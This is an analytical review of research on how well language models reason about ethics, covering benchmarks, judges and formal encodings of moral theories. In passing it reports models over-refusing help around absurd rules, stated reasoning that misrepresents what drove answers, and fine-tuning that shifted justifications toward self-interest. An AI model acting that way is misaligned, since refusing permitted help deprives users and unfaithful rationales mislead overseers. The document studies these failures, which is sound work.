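A model's score can depend heavily on whether researchers grade its thinking traces or its final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking traces satisfied only 32% of the criteria about identifying considerations, the lowest share of any model. When other researchers scored the final answers of 13 models against the same experts' criteria, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with 75 out of 100. Its traces may have scored badly because companies such as Google tend to show users a summary rather than the full trace.

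Long texts also have more chances to meet a criterion. To correct for this, a harder version of the benchmark multiplies each model's score by 1,000 and divides it by the average length of its responses in characters. A model that scores 40 with 500 characters gets 80, while one that scores 70 with 2,000 characters gets 35. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues object in *Position* (2026) that this encourages minimal responses that meet criteria without showing any reasoning.

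The judge, GPT-oss-120b, also makes mistakes. Its decisions were compared with human experts' on five groups of responses, and its lowest score was 76 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy. However, experts also wrote deliberately low-, medium- and high-quality answers to 30 dilemmas, and the scores distinguished them, which is some evidence that the criteria track quality.

### Whether the models or the criteria fell short

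In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that these results make models look worse than they are. The experts listed what a good analysis should contain, while the models had to write an analysis without knowing which points would count. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave seven models the experts' task of writing criteria for 100 dilemmas. GPT-oss-120b then checked whether the underlying point of each expert criterion appeared among the models' criteria.

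| Model | Score of its ordinary answer | Share of the experts' points in its criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify most of the relevant considerations. But in the table, Mistral 7B, a small and much older model, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the test may be too easy to separate good moral analysis from bad. Criteria such as "considers everyone affected" fit almost any dilemma. One could check this by comparing the experts' criteria for one case with those that a model wrote for a different case. If the share of matching criteria remained high, the models would be getting credit for generic advice.

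The rise from about 70 to 89 also has two possible causes, because both the task and the judge's question changed. A list only has to contain a criterion's underlying point, which is easier than fulfilling the criterion in an analysis. This difference matters most for the criteria about logical process, where the models had been weakest, because a list can include "explains how consent bears on confidentiality" without giving the explanation. Zhu and Lazar distinguish knowing the considerations from organising them into a sound argument.

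They also report that the criteria from 11 models contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the experts' criteria. Most of the extra points concern how the analysis is presented, such as balanced framing and connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. If we count only points about consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles, the models have 1,448 unique points and the experts have 1,330.

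Their last argument is that many of the experts' criteria were badly written. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of them as demanding too specific an answer and rewrote those, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score of thirteen models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria did combine several demands, and a model shouldn't lose all the points for missing one. But broader criteria are easier to meet, so higher scores were to be expected. The experts had also been instructed to write criteria specific to each dilemma, and rewriting can remove the detail that made a criterion demanding. After the rewriting, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

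*MoReBench* itself may provide the better argument for optimism. Lazar says in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that a score of 60% or 70% is hard to interpret because nobody knows what people would score. But the high-quality answers that experts wrote for the 30 dilemmas averaged 0.53 and 0.55. If these figures are on the same scale as the models' scores, the experts did worse than all 13 models, whose ordinary answers scored between 63 and 75 before the rewriting. The sample of 30 cases is small, and the experts may have been at a disadvantage because they wrote only about 500 words per answer. Still, a score of 70 is not evidence that models reason worse than people.

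### Noticing what matters

Whoever wrote these dilemmas had already decided which facts to include, but a nurse on a ward has to notice for herself that a patient is slurring her words. Kilov and colleagues call this ability moral sensitivity and tested it in six models from 2024 and early 2025: Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the first experiment, the models and 22 members of the public analysed 12 cases from earlier research. Almost 600 other people then compared the analyses in pairs, without any reference answer. Four of the models did significantly better than the public at identifying the morally relevant features, and none did significantly worse on any of the five questions.

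The second experiment used 12 new cases that had less morally loaded language and scattered the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Three models now did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered. The largest gap, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was modest and corresponds to raters preferring its answer to a person's about 41% of the time. The researchers had selected the best human answer for each case but used the first answer from each model.

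In the second experiment, professional philosophers did no better than the public on any question. This may be because moral philosophy doesn't help people notice what matters in everyday situations, or because the raters, who were not experts, couldn't recognise a better analysis. In that case, they may not have judged the models reliably either. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced the ratings.

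Lazar, who worked on this study, describes a later test with 1,000 cases and different results. Models listed the relevant features of each case, then listed them again after the researchers added irrelevant details, a surrounding chat transcript or other distractions. The two lists largely matched, and Lazar concludes that models "see right through the noise", although distractions badly confused one very small model.

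These results are compatible because the earlier experiment compared models with people, on cases that were new as well as noisy, while the later, larger test, as Lazar describes it, compared each model with itself. A model that overlooks the slurred speech in both the plain and noisy versions counts as fully consistent. The later test is therefore good evidence that distractions do little harm to current models, but it doesn't show that their original lists were complete.

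### Justifications that don't fit the choice

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked whether the reasons language models give match the choices they make. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek V3.1 and R1, two Llama models, Ministral 8B and four Qwen3 models. Other language models then sorted the more than 600 responses into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles.

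The judges put 86% of the responses in the top two stages, compared with the researchers' estimate of about 20% for human responses. The models' justifications mostly matched their choices, but some models gave high-stage justifications for choices that the researchers associate with lower stages. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B had the largest gaps between justification and choice. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to sound morally mature without reasoning that way, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

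The mismatch is important if the measurement is right, but measuring it requires assigning stages to choices. Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons, because someone at any stage can defend either stealing the drug or leaving it. The high stages are weak evidence of ventriloquism, since a good philosophy student would also appeal to principles, and nobody would conclude that she was pretending. Kasat and colleagues also claim that models respond almost identically to different dilemmas, but they found only that the responses belong to similar stages. Two responses at stage 5 can cite unrelated reasons and recommend opposite actions.

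The judges may share the models' tendencies. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions of the highest stages resemble what companies train models to produce, and say future work should check the classifications against human ones. They point out that three judges gave similar average stages, between 5.35 and 5.47, but judges with similar averages can still classify many individual responses differently.

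### What the comparison supports

The studies set different tasks and measured success in different ways, which accounts for much of their disagreement:

| Study | Newest models | Task | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilov and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 | Analyse 12 unfamiliar cases | Preferences of non-expert raters |
| Chiu and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | Analyse a dilemma | Experts' criteria |
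| Zhu and Lazar | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Write criteria for an analysis | Overlap with experts' criteria |
| Machidon and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pick grounds from a list | Similarity to annotators |
| Kasat and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 | Decide a classic dilemma and justify it | Stages assigned by models |

Models do best when they have to list considerations. There is weaker evidence that they notice what matters when nobody has prepared the case, because the only comparison with people used old models and 12 cases. The evidence is weakest that they can explain how considerations combine into a verdict. Models scored lowest on this in 2025, and writing criteria doesn't test it. Newer models may well do better on all three tasks.

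### Whether the stated reason produced the decision

Even a perfect analysis by a model might have nothing to do with how the model reached its verdict. Kasat and colleagues review earlier experiments, including some on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in which models' step-by-step explanations misrepresented what had influenced their answers. Machidon and colleagues therefore treat the grounds that models give as *expressed* grounds, without claiming that these grounds caused the verdicts. The thinking traces in *MoReBench* come before the final answers, but this doesn't prove that the answers depend on them. Across models, the quality of the traces was only weakly related to the quality of the final answers.

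Small changes in training can also alter a model's usual justifications. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models (LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B) further training on advice that either followed or broke ordinary norms of fairness. They tested the models on dilemmas such as whether an assistant should reveal a secret that its user is keeping from a partner. After the norm-breaking training, all three models' default justifications shifted from safety towards self-interest. Instructions at the start of a conversation could suppress this pattern or bring it out. The two sets of training examples differed in length as well as in norms, with the norm-breaking scenarios 2.3 times as long.

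Nguyen and colleagues think that a rationale is useful for accountability even if the model made it up afterwards, because we also hold people to the explanations they offer. This seems right when the rationale is discreditable. If an assistant says that it hid a debt to protect its own reputation, its developers have something to investigate. A respectable rationale is much less informative, because an instruction to sound respectable might have produced it.

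A better test is to repeat a case with the supposed reason removed or changed. In the toll-booth case, a researcher could replace the stolen car with a freshly washed one. If a model still rejects the excuse, the theft wasn't necessary for that verdict, even if the model had cited it as the reason.

Lazar describes two experiments of this kind. In one, researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, with each version strengthening the feature that makes an option worth choosing. A model that responds to that feature should choose stronger versions more often over the same alternative. The best models did so in 70% to 80% of cases, and GLM 4.5 Base, which lacks the later training that turns a model into an assistant, did so in about 10%. In the other experiment, users asked for help getting around rules, some of which were unjust, illegitimate or absurd. OpenAI's GPT models refused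 nearly as often when the rule was bad as when refusing was clearly justified. Grok mostly helped in both situations, while Claude and Gemini distinguished them better. A GPT model might write an excellent essay on why an absurd rule lacks authority, but that reason had little effect on whether it refused to help.

### The value problem and the norm problem

Most of these studies measure models' reasons against people's reasons. Annotators can overlook what matters, so a model that matches them might just share their mistakes. Kierans and colleagues separate two tasks that are easy to confuse here. The *value problem* is to predict the distribution

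$$P(j \mid q, \pi),$$

where $j$ is a judgement, $q$ a moral question and $\pi$ a population. If 70% of patients would disclose the record to the brother, a model solves this instance by predicting 70%. The *norm problem* is to take a question $q$ and a moral theory $T$, and produce a judgement together with a justification that validly derives it from $T$'s principles and the relevant features of the case. If $T$ permits disclosure only with genuine consent, the model should conclude that the sedated patient's record must stay private, whatever most patients would say.

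A model can solve either problem without solving the other. Kierans and colleagues argue that researchers often test for the first but report their results as evidence about the second. Several benchmarks rely on Moral Foundations Theory, which explains people's moral intuitions in terms of underlying concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. A high score on care is evidence that a model treats harm as important, but a utilitarian and a Kantian both do that and can still disagree about whether to harm one person to save five.

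Machidon and colleagues study reasons, but their work remains close to the value problem by these definitions, because it measures whether models give the reasons that people usually give. The part of *MoReBench* that specifies a theory comes closer to the norm problem, but it still relies on experts' criteria for each case, and nobody can check mechanically whether a conclusion follows from the theory.

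### Formal structures for scoring reasons

Kierans and colleagues blame this on a lack of shared, structured representations of moral theories. They reviewed nine benchmarks and found that only one, by Rao and colleagues, had part of a shared vocabulary for norms. They also mention two partial attempts to represent moral theories. Hammerton describes theories by the abstract properties they prioritise, and Tennant and colleagues turn theories into rewards in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal.

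Their complaint is more convincing about data than about formats. They don't cite Dietrich and List or Horty, whose formats supply much of what they ask for. A reasons structure lists the properties a theory treats as relevant and how they compare, so a scorer could check whether a rationale cites those properties. Default rules represent the steps from facts to obligations, and a scorer could use argumentation frameworks to test whether a rationale answers the objections to it.

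The toll-booth case needs only two default rules:

- $\delta_1$: using the toll road $\to$ pay the toll
- $\delta_2$: stole the car $\to$ return the car

The theory contains no rule that excludes $\delta_1$ when the driver has stolen the car, and the two obligations are compatible. Both rules are therefore binding, so the driver should pay the toll and return the car. A program could mark "the excuse fails because theft is wrong" as a correct verdict with an invalid derivation, since the theft supports only the second obligation. It could also credit a model that mentioned the theft but kept it separate from the toll, which the single-choice form couldn't do.

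None of the studies described here scores models' rationales this way. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues came close when they used a logic solver to confirm that their dilemmas were real conflicts, but they had a language model judge the arguments. The main obstacle is translating ordinary prose into rules. If a language model does the translating, it may repair a bad argument or damage a good one before the program checks it. Kierans and colleagues point out that there is no general method for finding the morally relevant features of a new situation, and formal structures can't be used until someone has found them.

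A theory can also be encoded in more than one way. Ethical egoism, for example, has two equally faithful reasons structures with different relevant properties. Two benchmarks that used different structures could mark the same rationale differently, so a fair scorer would have to accept any derivation that is valid in a reasonable version of the theory.

Machidon and colleagues' 100 deontology items would be a manageable place to start. Each contains one duty or request and one excuse, so a few rules per item might be enough. Annotators have already recorded whether they think each excuse is relevant. Experts could write the rules without seeing those answers, and any item where the rules' result differed from the annotators' answer would need review before it was used to score a model.
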